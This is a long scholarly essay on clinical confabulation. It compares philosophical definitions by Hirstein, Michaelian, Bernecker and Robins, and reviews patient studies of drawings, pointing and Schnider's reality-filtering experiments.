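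Robins objects that this account assumes patients make more errors than healthy people, when listeners may just notice patients' errors more or treat their reports with more suspicion. Michaelian replies that his claim is about processes, not people. A patient may rely on an unreliable process more or less often. The man with the newspaper can therefore know that it is Tuesday, even if he confabulated about the weekday on Monday and will do so again on Wednesday. Like Hirstein, Michaelian can distinguish informed answers from lucky ones, although his theory is about remembered events and covers weekdays only by extension.

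Michaelian is less sure than Hirstein that confabulation also requires a fault in how the patient checks his memories. A man's damaged memory might keep producing bad stories, which he normally notices and rejects. If he fails to reject one, his checking has slipped, as anyone's can, but it has not broken down. Michaelian thinks that refusing to call this confabulation would hide how much the man has in common with typical confabulating patients.

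The toast case is harder for Michaelian. Reporting the usual breakfast is a reliable way of describing today's, so according to the table the patient is remembering, even though he has retained nothing from this morning. Michaelian can accept this, since his theory allows people to remember events without retaining any information from them. But if the kitchen switches to porridge, the same patient doing the same thing would count as confabulating. The words "under normal conditions" do not obviously help, because it is hard to say which conditions are normal for a man who retired 20 years ago and now lives on a ward.

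### Bernecker's missing link

Bernecker thinks confabulation lacks a causal connection with the past. When someone genuinely remembers an event, he represents it as he does now because of how he represented it then. On Bernecker's counterfactual test, a person is remembering if, had his past representation been different, he would now seem to remember something correspondingly different. Otherwise he is confabulating. He is also confabulating if there was no past representation at all, as with the hypochondriac whose cancer nobody detected.

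This test gives a definite answer about the toast. If the patient had eaten porridge this morning, he would still seem to remember toast. He is therefore confabulating, even though toast is what he ate and even though he is right nearly every day. The weekday works in much the same way. The man who is right by luck would have been just as likely to say "Tuesday" on a Wednesday, but the man who read the newspaper would have said "Wednesday". (Strictly, Bernecker's theory covers only what people seem to remember, so this is an extension of it.)

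Bernecker uses an example to show that remembering an event takes more than some causal connection to it. Jane is severely depressed and convinced that nobody likes her. Whenever she meets someone friendly, her memory gradually turns the meeting into an unfriendly one. Then she meets Jennifer, who openly dislikes her, and later she seems to remember that Jennifer disliked her. The apparent memory is true, and the meeting helped to cause it. But Jane would have had the same apparent memory if Jennifer had been charming, so she does not remember Jennifer's dislike.

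Bernecker takes another case from a 1966 paper by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher. Kent has a car accident, and shortly afterwards a second accident wipes out his memory of the first. A hypnotist then makes him believe that he was in an accident at a certain time and place, and by coincidence the description fits the first one. Kent now describes his accident correctly without remembering it. But suppose the hypnotist would not have planted the belief unless it was true. Kent's apparent memory would then vary with the facts, and Bernecker is inclined to say that such a roundabout link is compatible with remembering. Many people will find that hard to accept. He says that his theory of confabulation does not depend on it, but the case does show how much the counterfactual test leaves open about how the past has to shape the memory.

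Robins also defends a causal theory. She defines mnemonic confabulation as seeming to remember a particular event when the seeming memory has no relation to any event or experience in one's past. Either no such event took place, or any resemblance to one is a coincidence. She had earlier required confabulations to be false as well, but dropped the requirement after Michaelian and Bernecker objected.

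Robins's definition fits the hypochondriac and Kent, but not the patients with misplaced memories. SD's race had a good deal to do with events in his past, and the office worker's inventory presumably did too. If *any* relation to a past event is enough to rule out confabulation, many of the stories that doctors originally used the word for no longer qualify. Robins suggests that thinking of one event and filling in the content from another may be a form of misremembering. She could reply that only the event the patient claims to remember matters, and that the office worker's story isn't related to any such event because there was no inventory yesterday.

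That reply would not deal with a case that Michaelian describes. Smith has a malfunctioning memory and gives an inaccurate account of his day. The account contains one genuine trace of the day, that he talked to his wife, but he has invented the topic and the place. Smith is not remembering that conversation, and Michaelian argues that he still would not be if the invented details happened to be correct. An account can therefore have some relation to the right event and still be a confabulation. Bernecker's test works better here because one can apply it to each detail separately. If Smith had talked to his wife about something else, he would still have named the same topic.

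Philosophers have not settled whether remembering requires a causal connection. Bernecker (2025) still defines memory in causal terms. *Is De Brigard a simulationist?* (Michaelian, Álvarez and Openshaw, 2025) lists this question as one of three on which the simulation theory and the classical causal theory disagree. The answer partly determines whether the man with the toast is confabulating.

### Jill and the Kennedy date

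Bernecker has a more general argument against defining confabulation as ill-grounded memory. If some genuine memories are unjustified and some confabulations are justified, then justification cannot distinguish the two.

His example of an unjustified memory is Jill, who learned long ago that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. As a practical joke, her friends tell her that it happened in 1964 and show her plausible but misleading evidence. Jill still believes that it was 1963, and according to Bernecker she still remembers this. But she cannot rule out what her friends told her, so her belief is no longer justified and she no longer knows the date.

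Suppose Jill ignores the evidence and keeps saying "1963" with complete confidence. Nobody would call her a confabulator, though she might seem to meet all six of Hirstein's conditions. Hirstein can reply that his fifth condition is about what she would realise if her brain were working properly, and there is nothing wrong with Jill's brain; she is being stubborn. The example is a stronger objection to the simple idea that confabulations are unjustified memories than to his full definition.

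Michaelian replies that the example does not undermine his account, because reliability and justification are different things. He compares memory to a coffee machine. A reliable machine tends to produce drinkable coffee, but its reliability does not determine whether anyone ought to drink a particular cup. Similarly, Jill's memory of the date came from a reliable process, and her friends' trick did not change that. She may no longer be entitled to believe the date, but she is still remembering it. This seems a good answer, and it also shows that Bernecker was wrong to treat Michaelian's and Hirstein's accounts as two versions of one theory.

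Bernecker's example of a justified confabulation is *boundary extension*. After looking at a picture of a scene, people often remember seeing a little more of the scene than the picture showed. The part they add is usually a good prediction of what lay beyond the edge. Bernecker argues that these memories are confabulations produced by a reliable process, so anyone who equates justification with reliability must admit that some confabulations are justified.

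Michaelian denies that they are confabulations, and has a stronger case than Bernecker. Healthy people extend boundaries all the time, and if each instance were a confabulation, a large share of ordinary memories would be too. Bernecker's article is also inconsistent. He states in one place that boundary extension violates the requirement that a memory be faithful to the original experience, but in another he lists it among the processes that leave a memory faithful.

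Bernecker also points out that many confabulations are coherent. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it fits well with the person's other beliefs, and on that view a patient with a consistent enough story is justified in believing it. But neither Hirstein nor Michaelian thinks coherence is enough. One could equally well conclude that a theory of justification is flawed if it implies that MG was justified in believing in his friend.

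### What can still be said for falsity

The lucky "Tuesday" is a serious objection to making falsity part of the definition of confabulation, but a weaker objection to using it to identify confabulation in a clinic. An examiner cannot observe an unreliable process or a missing causal link, but can count wrong answers. Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery, a set of questions about the patient's past, present and future, has revealed confabulations about all three in 20 patients with various kinds of brain damage. Michaelian concedes that a definition in terms of false beliefs may be good enough for most clinical purposes.

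Lucky answers only slightly distort a count of confabulations based on errors. If a patient names weekdays at random on 35 occasions, he will be wrong about 30 times, so the count will miss about five confabulations. The examiner could correct for this by multiplying the errors by 7/6. He cannot do the same for "What did you do yesterday?", because nobody knows how many answers the patient might have given. But a detailed answer to that question is very unlikely to be true by chance, unless the patient is describing a routine he still follows.

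Errors are also evidence for the other accounts. Bernecker says that neither his theory nor Michaelian's has an advantage in the clinic, since both depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Michaelian replies that an examiner can estimate a process's reliability from repeated use, whereas nobody can change what the patient ate this morning to see whether his memory of it changes. But an examiner can give him a different breakfast tomorrow and ask him about it then. This tests tomorrow's memory rather than today's, but Michaelian makes the same kind of inference when he judges one use of a process by its other uses.

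Asking a patient the day on five different days is a small experiment of this type, because the correct answer changes and the examiner sees whether the patient's answer changes with it. Four errors in a row are good evidence that it does not. They suggest that his thoughts about the weekday are ill-grounded, that the process behind them is unreliable, and that his answers have little connection with the actual day. So on all three accounts, the four false answers are a large part of the reason for doubting the true one.

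A record of errors can mislead if the errors have a common cause. A healthy woman who loses track of a day on holiday may get the weekday wrong from Friday to Monday because of that one mistake. An examiner can usually find out whether the errors share a cause by telling her the date. She will see where she went wrong and get the next day right, but a patient with severe amnesia may not.

Relying on whether an answer is true is riskiest when there is no record of earlier answers. If a doctor asks a disoriented man what day it is only once, on the morning he is due to go home, the man has a one-in-seven chance of passing by guessing.

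## Patients who act out, draw or point to what never happened

One of Armin Schnider's patients, a 58-year-old woman, was in hospital because an aneurysm (a weak, bulging section of an artery) had burst in her brain. She believed she was at home and had to feed her baby, although her child was by then over 30. Another patient, a tax accountant, had lost much of his orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes, in an accident. He walked out of the hospital because he thought a taxi was waiting downstairs to take him to a meeting with the county's financial director. A dentist repeatedly left the hospital to treat patients he believed were waiting at his clinic.

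The traditional definition requires a report, so it covers what these patients said about the baby, the meeting and the clinic, but not the two men's actions when they got up and left.

### Going to work from a hospital ward

All three patients had behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, the syndrome in which amnesic, disoriented patients act on their confabulations. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, adds that their false ideas mostly come from real experiences, especially habits, and that they justify their actions with stories that sound invented. A retired psychiatrist kept leaving her therapy sessions because she thought she worked at the clinic and had patients to see. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files, convinced she was due in court.

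Schnider credits Korsakoff with the first description of the syndrome. If that is right, patients who acted on their false ideas were among the earliest cases of confabulation, and nobody had to broaden the concept later to include them.

Such patients often have a favourite topic, as the dentist did, but questioning usually shows that they are wrong about their situation in general. Evidence does little to correct them. One man in a hospital in Berne thought he was in Bordeaux. He agreed that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but insisted that he was not crazy and knew where he was. The psychiatrist kept leaving her sessions to look for the patients she was expecting, though she never found them. Schnider explains this as a failure to filter out memories irrelevant to the present, and he tested this idea with a picture-recognition task.

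In a lecture summary, *Confabulation and Reality Filtering*, Schnider describes most confabulations as verbal statements with no effect on behaviour. He says that confabulations patients act on are rare, and that some of these patients act on their false ideas only intermittently. A doctor who generalised from typical cases would therefore mention speech in a definition, as several doctors have.

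Dalla Barba's 1993 definition instead covers "statements and actions", so the dentist's departures fit it whether or not he speaks. But researchers who use this definition still mostly study what patients say. In *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016) tested 13 confabulating amnesic patients twice, about a year apart on average, with the 165 questions of the Confabulation Battery. They gave the example of a patient, in hospital and in a wheelchair, who confabulated that he was going to work the next day. The battery scores only answers to questions, so it would have missed the confabulation if he had said nothing and wheeled himself towards the exit in the morning.

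*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* uses the same definition for two patients. A woman who was shown pictures of foreign cities described trips there that she had never made, and a man was certain that his sister was stealing from his house. Both patients expressed their confabulations in speech. The definition also allows for actions, but these two papers provide little evidence about whether it should.

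### Houses, churches and wineglasses

Drawings are easier to score than attempts to leave a building. In *When Rey-Osterrieth's Complex Figure Becomes a Church*, Pelati, Castiglioni and colleagues (2011) reviewed the records of 267 patients with dementia or milder cognitive impairment. Each patient had copied the Rey-Osterrieth figure, a line drawing designed to look like nothing in particular. After 20 minutes of verbal tasks, the examiner asked them, without warning, to draw the figure from memory.

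Amnesic patients usually copy this figure well enough and then remember little or none of it. But 14 of the 267 drew a recognisable object instead. Ten drew a house or a church, and the others drew a face, a human figure, a fish and a flower pot. (The paper's abstract gives the proportion as 4.9%, but 14 out of 267 is 5.2%, which is the figure in its results.)

A drawing counted only if two neuropsychologists, who did not know the patients' diagnoses, agreed that it was unrelated to the original and clearly showed something. They excluded ambiguous drawings, drawings in which a recognisable object, such as a front door, appeared within a partly correct figure, and patients who realised that their recall had failed. The resulting count of 14 patients is therefore probably too low.

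Moscovitch had already cited studies from 1978 and 1992 of confabulation in drawings, although Pelati and colleagues believed that nobody had formally reported it before them. *'Wineglass' Confabulations Among Brain-Damaged Alcoholics on the Wechsler Memory Scale-Revised Visual Reproduction* (Welch, Gilliland and colleagues, 1997) describes another example, from a test in which patients look at a design on a card and then draw it from memory. Six of 30 alcoholic patients with brain damage rotated one of the designs by 90 degrees and gave it a bowl and stem, so that it resembled a wineglass. None of the 132 other patients did so, although they included other alcoholic patients as well as people with Parkinson's disease or epilepsy.

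If six wineglasses were distributed at random among these 162 people, all six would fall in the group of 30 about once in 38,500 tries. This figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the researchers presumably decided to count wineglasses after noticing them in the drawings. The result is still hard to attribute to chance. The six patients who drew wineglasses had also been drinking for longer and had stopped more recently than the other brain-damaged alcoholic patients.

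A critic might say that these are ordinary memory errors, and an explanation from Pelati and colleagues gives this some support. They suggest that while patients are copying the figure, part of it automatically makes them think of a roof or a face. On this account, they later forget the lines but remember the idea of a house, so they draw one. Healthy people make similar mistakes with lists of related words, and Michaelian calls those mistakes misremembering, not confabulation.

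The patients may have forgotten the task as well as the figure. Many people would draw a house, a face, a fish or a flower pot if they were handed a blank sheet and told to draw something. One patient with frontotemporal dementia drew a house with a garden and a woman inside, and said that the woman was herself. She may have been drawing her own home. If so, she was not trying to reproduce the test figure, and her drawing was not a mistaken answer about what it looked like.

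Pelati and colleagues propose giving such patients a different abstract figure, which would help decide between these explanations. If the same people drew houses again, the roof-like details of the first figure could not be the reason.

The wineglasses are better evidence. When the examiners asked, the patients who recognised their drawing as a wineglass or something similar said that they had drawn it as it was originally shown to them. They understood the task and sincerely gave a wrong answer. Although they eventually put the claim into words, they had already made it by drawing, which counts against requiring confabulations to be in words. The examiner's question only confirmed what the drawing was supposed to show.

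Confabulation is hard to separate from ordinary error in spoken answers as well as in drawings. Dalla Barba and colleagues admit that they had to draw the line arbitrarily for spoken answers. They counted a wrong year as a confabulation only if it was more than five years out, a wrong hour only if it was more than four hours out, and a wrong weekday only if it was more than three days out. But no two weekdays are more than three days apart if one counts in the shorter direction, so by that method no wrong weekday could count as a confabulation. For most other questions, four raters judged which answers were major discrepancies and which were minor distortions, and they agreed every time. Replacing a whole abstract figure with a church also seems to be a major discrepancy.

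In the dementia study, patients who confabulated in drawings were more likely than the others to confabulate in speech. Of the 267 patients, 53 confabulated when they retold a short story, meaning that both neuropsychologists found at least one element unrelated to the story. These 53 included six of the 14 patients who drew objects (43%) and 47 of the other 253 (19%). This suggests some common cause, though the numbers are small and the other eight patients who drew an object did not confabulate about the story. Of the 42 patients with only mild impairment, six confabulated in words but none drew an object.

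Some clinicians now apply the word "confabulation" to drawings without much argument. *Perseverations and non-verbal confabulations on the Rey-Osterrieth Complex Figure Test* (2012) describes a patient with frontotemporal dementia who confabulated on this test. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* uses such drawings to measure improvement and reports that patients produced fewer confabulations in them after nine treatment sessions over three weeks.

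### Pointing to the cloth

Before epilepsy surgery, doctors sometimes anaesthetise one half of the patient's brain for a few minutes by injecting a drug into the artery that supplies it. This procedure, called the Wada test, shows which hemisphere the patient relies on for speech and memory. It also temporarily weakens the opposite side of the body.

In *Anosognosia and confabulation during the Wada test*, Lu, Barrett and colleagues (1997) used the test to study 17 patients. An examiner touched the patient's weak hand with sandpaper, metal or cloth in half of the trials, and nobody touched it in the other half. The researchers had trained the patients to show by pointing whether they had felt anything and, if so, which material it was. Patients who were unsure could point to a question mark.

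Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether confabulation explains why some patients deny that they are paralysed. They counted a response as a confabulation if the patient pointed to any of the materials when nobody had touched the hand. Patients did this with either hemisphere anaesthetised, and whether or not they denied their paralysis. Those who denied it admitted uncertainty about as often as the rest. The researchers concluded that confabulation and denial of paralysis are independent disorders.

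This case is a better reason than any of the drawings to think that confabulations need not be in words. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, so a patient whose left hemisphere is asleep may be unable to talk. If confabulations had to be in words, nothing he pointed to while he couldn't speak could be a confabulation, whereas saying "cloth" once he recovered his speech could be. But when someone has asked what touched his hand, pointing to the cloth means "cloth", so losing his speech changes only how he answers.

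It is less certain that every such response was a confabulation. The question mark let the patient indicate that he did not know, but the scoring did not require him to be confident, so he might have pointed to the cloth as his best guess from a vague impression. The anaesthetic might also have caused a real sensation in his hand, which he reported as well as he could.

The researchers also counted only false answers. A patient who felt nothing and picked a material at random would be right in a third of the trials with touch, and these correct guesses would not count.

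People who reserve "confabulation" for false memories will reject this example for another reason, since the patients were reporting what they felt at that moment. But a definition can require a memory without requiring words. The wineglasses were wrong answers about something the patients had seen earlier, so they count against the verbal requirement even under this narrower definition.

### Does a confabulation need an audience?

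Moscovitch (1989) objects that Talland and Berlyne restrict confabulation to verbal statements (although Berlyne's one-sentence definition does not mention speech). One of Moscovitch's patients mistook his hospital room for his office and tried to leave for home every evening. Moscovitch thinks such actions "can convey the same type of information" as the patient's spoken denials that he was in hospital. He later made the same argument about a patient who treated the nurses as office staff.

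However, observers can usually learn less about a patient's beliefs from an action than from a sentence. A patient who knew he was in hospital, and was tired of it, might also try to go home every evening. On the day the doctors discharged him, leaving would be the right thing to do. The staff knew about the imaginary office because the man also talked. Similarly, nobody who saw the tax accountant walking towards the exit could have worked out that he was expecting a taxi, let alone a meeting with the financial director. There is less doubt about what patients believe when one gives a nurse letters to type, or when a lawyer searches a hospital room for her files.

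"Convey" is also ambiguous. A man's muddy boots convey that he has been in a field, but he has not told anyone so. Similarly, the patient who leaves for home in the evening is not trying to inform the staff of anything. An opponent can therefore say that his departure only *shows* that he has a false belief, and that he confabulates when a nurse stops him and he explains where he is going. Schnider's own description of the syndrome partly supports this view. He writes that patients act on false ideas and justify their actions with invented stories, and he calls the stories "confabulations".

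Hirstein takes a position between these two. The first of his six conditions replaces "report" with "claim", and he says that people can make claims by drawing or pointing, but he doesn't mention other actions. His wording gives plausible results for the test cases, because someone who points to the cloth or draws a wineglass is answering a question, while the dentist who slips out without speaking is not. If "claim" were stretched to cover the dentist, a woman who takes an umbrella to work would be claiming that it will rain, when she only believes it and acts on it.

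On Hirstein's definition, a confabulation need not be in words but must communicate something. It is not obvious why. Lying requires communication because a liar wants to change what somebody else believes, so a man who plans to deceive his wife has not lied until he tells her something. A confabulating patient is not trying to change anyone's beliefs, so this reason doesn't apply to him. Requiring communication doesn't help to exclude delusions either, since a man who believes his neighbours are poisoning him can explain this to a doctor and it will still be a delusion.

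One reason to require the patient to do something is that confabulating would otherwise differ little from having a false memory, and we already have the term "false memory". Suppose the dentist lies in bed all morning, silently convinced that he is late for his first appointment. Fotopoulou's definition would apparently count this as confabulation, because it requires a false memory but doesn't require the patient to express it.

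Moscovitch's theory of what goes wrong suggests a reason to stop short of this. He thinks that patients confabulate when a search of memory produces something faulty and they respond without checking it properly. A response can be a sentence or a drawing, but it can also be a walk to the bus stop. In each case the patient had an opportunity to catch the mistake before acting on it, and did not. The dentist lying in bed has not yet responded, and might still look around and notice that he is on a ward. (This is a reason to require some outward behaviour, though not a conclusive one, since a patient could fail to check his thoughts even if he never acted on them.)

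This seems to be the better view. A dentist who sets off for his clinic without a word is like the retired office worker who silently puts on his tie, and his silence doesn't suggest a different disorder. Hirstein could cover such cases by changing the first condition so that Jan either claims that *p* or acts on it. The woman with the umbrella would still not be confabulating if she had checked the forecast, because her belief would not be ill-grounded.

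Someone who reserves "confabulation" for what patients communicate can say that the silent dentist acted on a false belief. This usage is reasonable as long as nobody concludes from it that he needs less supervision.

A nurse who wants to know why a patient is heading for the door will usually have to ask him. His answer is a spoken report, which the traditional definition requires. But it is imperfect evidence of why he got up, because he may have made up the reason when she asked.

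## Amnesic patients who confabulate and those who do not

The 58-year-old woman who thought she had to feed her baby scored almost the same on a word-list test as a 48-year-old man in the same rehabilitation unit. A cardiac arrest had probably damaged the man's hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that people need to form new memories. Both patients heard a list of 16 words five times. On the fifth attempt each recalled five words, and after a delay neither recalled any. But the woman packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, while the staff never saw the man act on a false idea. He also produced only one wrong word in the whole test.

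Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested the woman and the man along with 14 other amnesic patients. Explaining the woman's confabulations by her amnesia also requires explaining why the man's amnesia did not have the same effect.

The answer depends on what "memory damage" means. It can mean *lost storage*, where the patient has not kept the information. It can mean *faulty retrieval or selection*, where the patient has kept the information but recalls the wrong memory, or takes an old memory to be about the present. Or it can mean that the patient has a *false memory*, whatever the cause.

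### Amnesia without confabulation

People who lose the hippocampus on both sides of the brain become severely amnesic, but Dalla Barba and La Corte maintain that those with complete damage do not confabulate. Such patients cannot recall any event from their own past or imagine one in their own future, although they still know a good deal about the world. They can say that France is a republic and suggest what the next big breakthrough in medicine might be. If losing stored memories were enough to cause confabulation, these patients should confabulate more than anyone.

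Dalla Barba and La Corte go further and argue that people can confabulate only if their hippocampus is at least partly intact. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal lesions, and count another 28 whose hippocampi were normal. Schnider disagrees. He writes that confabulating patients often have no hippocampal damage but can also have the most severe kind, and that such damage does not prevent confabulation. He cites the young lawyer who searched for her files, but Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that the inflammation was pronounced in her left hippocampus and only mild in her right. Their claim is hard to test because few people lose both hippocampi completely. But both sides agree that many severely amnesic patients do not confabulate the way the lawyer did.

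The number of amnesic patients who seem free of confabulation depends on how thoroughly they are tested. Nahum and colleagues gave 19 of their 29 patients Dalla Barba's long questionnaire, on which healthy people normally give no confabulated answers. All 19 gave at least one, but four gave only one, while the man who talked about his spy missions gave 21. Amnesia may therefore be enough to cause an occasional false answer, but it is not enough to cause frequent confabulation or to make a patient try to leave the hospital to go to work.

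### "Who is Princess Lolita?"

If embarrassment made amnesic patients invent answers, those who confabulate more might be less willing to leave a gap in their memory unfilled. Schnider and colleagues tested this with 30 questions. Half were about real people, places and words, such as "Where is Los Angeles?", and half were about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Nobody can remember who Princess Lolita is, so every patient has a gap to fill when asked about her.

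Healthy people answered an average of 0.8 of the 15 fake questions. Amnesic patients who did not act on their confabulations answered 1.1, and patients who acted on them answered 3.2. The differences were not statistically significant, and Schnider and colleagues concluded that confabulating patients have no general tendency to fill gaps.

Individual scores varied widely, however. Only five of the patients who acted on their confabulations took this test, and the published mean, median and range imply that they answered 0, 0, 1, 7 and 8 of the fake questions. Two of the five explained about half of the things that do not exist, and the other three behaved like everybody else. With so few patients, the result cannot rule out that confabulating patients are readier to answer on average, but it does show that a patient can confabulate without being ready to answer any question he is asked. One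 of the two who answered no fake questions was a 45-year-old man with a head injury from a motorcycle accident. He once walked into a doctor's office and asked to use the telephone to arrange that afternoon's deer hunt.

A 1977 experiment cited by Schnider and colleagues put more pressure on patients. The examiners asked very difficult questions and noted which ones each patient could not answer. Later they repeated those questions, telling the patient that he had answered them the first time but the examiner had forgotten to write the answers down. Patients who confabulated more were no more likely to come up with an answer.

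Nahum and colleagues reused the fake questions in 2012. Patients who acted on their confabulations again did not answer significantly more fake questions than the other patients. But across all patients, the number of fake questions answered correlated with the number of confabulations on Dalla Barba's questionnaire (r = 0.69, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Nahum and colleagues took this as some support for the idea that people fill gaps, consciously or not, when they give false answers in conversation.

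This correlation depends heavily on the man with the spy missions, who had the highest score on both measures. The published scores of the other 14 patients give a correlation of only about 0.30, which could easily be chance. He also had severe and widespread cognitive problems, so he is a poor guide to why other patients confabulate.

*Confabulations (II)*, a review of theories of confabulation, calls the early gap-filling models outdated. This seems right about a general urge to answer. The fake questions are a weaker test of whether patients fill gaps in their memories of their own lives. Patients can admit without embarrassment that they have never heard of Princess Lolita, because they have no reason to think they should have, but they have every reason to think they should know what they did yesterday.

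### Some confabulating patients have stored the information

To recall a list of words, a person must have stored them and be able to find them again, so a failure to recall them does not show which of these went wrong. Schnider and colleagues therefore also gave their patients recognition tests, in which a person only has to say whether he has seen something before.

Each test consisted of 120 items, each shown on a screen for two seconds. Some items recurred several times, with an average of about 20 others in between, more than the six or so that people can hold in short-term memory. Several of the amnesic patients scored in the normal range, including some who acted on their confabulations, although none of the 16 had recalled more than four words from the list after a delay. The recognition scores of those who acted on confabulations did not differ significantly from those of the others.

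A 62-year-old woman who had had a small stroke (very probably the one who told Dr S about the camel) recognised made-up words and meaningless designs as well as healthy people do, but she had trouble placing memories in time. When the examiners showed her one word from a list she had learned an hour before and one from a list she had learned two hours before, she could not tell which she had learned first. A person with this problem could easily believe that a camel from two weeks ago was part of this morning's physiotherapy.

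These results are evidence against the view that lost storage explains confabulation, but they are not conclusive. With 20 items in between, a patient has to remember a picture for only about a minute. A patient might do that and still forget most of the day's events by evening. Schnider's next experiment required patients to remember for an hour.

### The same pictures twice

The experiment uses the recognition test with drawings of everyday objects. Eight drawings appear six times each, and 72 others appear once. For every drawing, the patient says whether he has already seen it during this run. The first run is fairly simple because every drawing is new when it first appears. If a kettle looks familiar, it must be a repeat, and the right answer is "yes".

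An hour later the patient repeats the test with the same drawings, but different ones recur. The examiner tells him to forget the earlier test and to say "yes" only when a drawing has already appeared in the present run. Every drawing now looks familiar, so familiarity no longer helps him. When the kettle first comes up, the right answer is "no", because he has seen it only in the earlier test. He has to sense whether his memory of the kettle belongs to what is happening now or to the past.

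For each run, Schnider and colleagues divided a patient's false alarms (wrongly saying "yes") by his hits (rightly saying "yes"). They then subtracted the first run's result from the second's. A patient with 30 hits in both runs, but 3 false alarms in the first and 18 in the second, scores 18/30 − 3/30, or 0.5. A patient whose memory is simply poor makes many mistakes in both runs, and the subtraction removes most of them.

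All five patients with spontaneous confabulation who took the test scored higher than any of the ten other amnesic patients. If the test had nothing to do with confabulation, those five would have the five highest scores out of 15 only once in 3,003 times. The other amnesic patients did about as well as healthy people. Among the five, the man who had acted on his confabulations only very occasionally scored closest to the other amnesic patients.

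This mistake is the best evidence against lost storage, because a patient who had completely forgotten the first run could not make it. The kettle would look new to him, and he would correctly say "no". The patients who failed had retained the drawings in memory for an hour but could not tell that they belonged to the earlier run.

### The orbitofrontal cortex

Schnider calls the ability that these patients lack *orbitofrontal reality filtering*. When healthy people did the first run in a brain scanner, the hippocampal area became active. When they repeated the task, the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex became active, which is the rear part of the region above the eyes, near the midline. Schnider also superimposed the brain lesions of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months, and the lesions overlapped most in this same area. As individual patients regained the ability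 to reject drawings from an earlier run, they stopped confabulating and came to know where they were.

The filter seems to work very fast. In recordings of healthy people's brain activity, a drawing that was familiar but had not yet appeared in the current run had a distinctive effect after 200 to 300 milliseconds. The activity linked to recognising drawings came later, at about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider infers that people sort memories into "now" and "not now" before they are aware of what they are remembering. This would help to explain why confabulating patients are so certain, since by the time a patient thinks of his office, it already seems to him to be part of today.

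Schnider connects the filter with *extinction*, which is learning that an expected event no longer happens. Monkeys with damage to the same area keep choosing an object after it has stopped bringing a reward. Nahum and colleagues tested their patients for a similar problem by asking them to predict which of two faces on a screen would have a black disc on its nose. After four to six correct choices, the disc did not appear, which meant the patient should switch to the other face. Patients with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation stuck with the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other amnesic patients. The retired psychiatrist made a similar mistake when she kept looking for patients she never found.

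But damage to this region does not always lead to confabulation of this kind. Two of the ten comparison patients in the 1996 study had lesions in or near the orbitofrontal cortex, and so did at least three of the 19 patients without the syndrome in 2012. Schnider could reply that the damage has to reach the right spot. Dalla Barba and La Corte object that spontaneous confabulation also occurs in patients whose orbitofrontal cortex and related structures are intact. They say researchers have linked confabulation of one kind or another to lesions in more than 20 brain regions. Schnider's claim is harder to refute than it first appears, because it covers only behaviourally spontaneous confabulation and allows for damage to any region directly connected with the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex.

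The severity of the amnesia matters too. In the 2012 study, the patients who acted on their confabulations recalled fewer words after a delay than the others did. Nahum and colleagues used this score and the errors on the faces task to correctly classify all ten of them and 16 of 18 other patients. Lost storage may therefore make this syndrome more likely, though it does not explain it.

### False words and false plans

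Schnider and colleagues measured provoked confabulation by counting intrusions (false words) on the word list. Healthy people produce about one. Four of the patients show that provoked and spontaneous confabulation can occur separately or together. If provoked confabulation were a mild form of spontaneous confabulation, everyone with spontaneous confabulation should also show the provoked kind.

| Patient | Words recalled at the fifth attempt | False words in the whole test | Acted on false ideas? |
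|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 58, burst aneurysm | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Man, 45, motorcycle accident | 6 | 26 | Yes |
| Man, 48, cardiac arrest | 5 | 1 | No |
| Woman, 42, hit by a car | 11 | 37 | No |

The woman hit by a car always knew where she was and soon managed her daily life by herself. She never confabulated in conversation. Most of her 37 false words came from other tests, some taken days before. The woman with the aneurysm was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list, and she offered no false words, but she mistook another patient's room for her living room.

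Each problem occurs without the other, a pattern psychologists call a *double dissociation*. This is good evidence that neither is just a stronger version of the other. Schnider and colleagues also found that patients who produced more false words tended to recall more of the right ones. They suggest that some patients search their damaged memory harder and so find more of both. The 42-year-old woman fits this well, but Nahum and colleagues did not find the same correlation in their patients.

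Calling the false words "provoked confabulations" makes the result sound more general than it is. Giving a wrong word in a list differs greatly from telling a doctor that one has been married for four months, although both are responses to a request. Nahum and colleagues counted the two separately and found that false answers to questions, unlike false words, were associated with acting on confabulations. Patients with the behavioural syndrome gave ten confabulated answers on average, and the others gave five. Much of this difference came from questions about the date and place, and it was no longer statistically significant without them.

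Individual patients still differed. A 49-year-old man acted on false ideas but gave only one confabulated answer, while a 52-year-old man gave seven and acted on none of them. Nahum and colleagues conclude that "provoked confabulation" is not useful for explaining causes, because it combines false words and false answers, which are largely unrelated.

### Faulty checking or a disturbed sense of time

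Schnider's filter is supposed to work before a person is aware of remembering anything. Gilboa and Moscovitch put more weight on how people search their memory and check what they find. On their *strategic retrieval* account, a confabulating patient brings up a wrong memory and then fails to reject it.

In a later version of the theory, *Strategic retrieval, confabulations, and delusions* (2009), confabulation requires several failures at once. People normally have a quick, preconscious feeling about whether a memory is right, and they can also examine it consciously and decide whether to act on it. This would explain why amnesia alone does not make people confabulate. It might also explain the behavior of a 53-year-old woman in Schnider's 1996 study. She made up a story about why the hospital had to be in a different city and invented unrealistic plans for the day, but never tried to carry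 them out. She may have lost the ability to check her ideas but kept some control over whether she acted on them.

According to Nahum and colleagues, the supporting evidence includes a study in which confabulating patients retold fairy tales and Bible stories and got more of the details wrong than other patients did. This result is hard to explain on Schnider's account, because a story like Little Red Riding Hood does not belong to any particular time in a patient's life, so mistaking the past for the present should not affect how patients retell it. But Nahum and colleagues also point out that some patients with extremely severe confusion about reality make no such errors about general knowledge.

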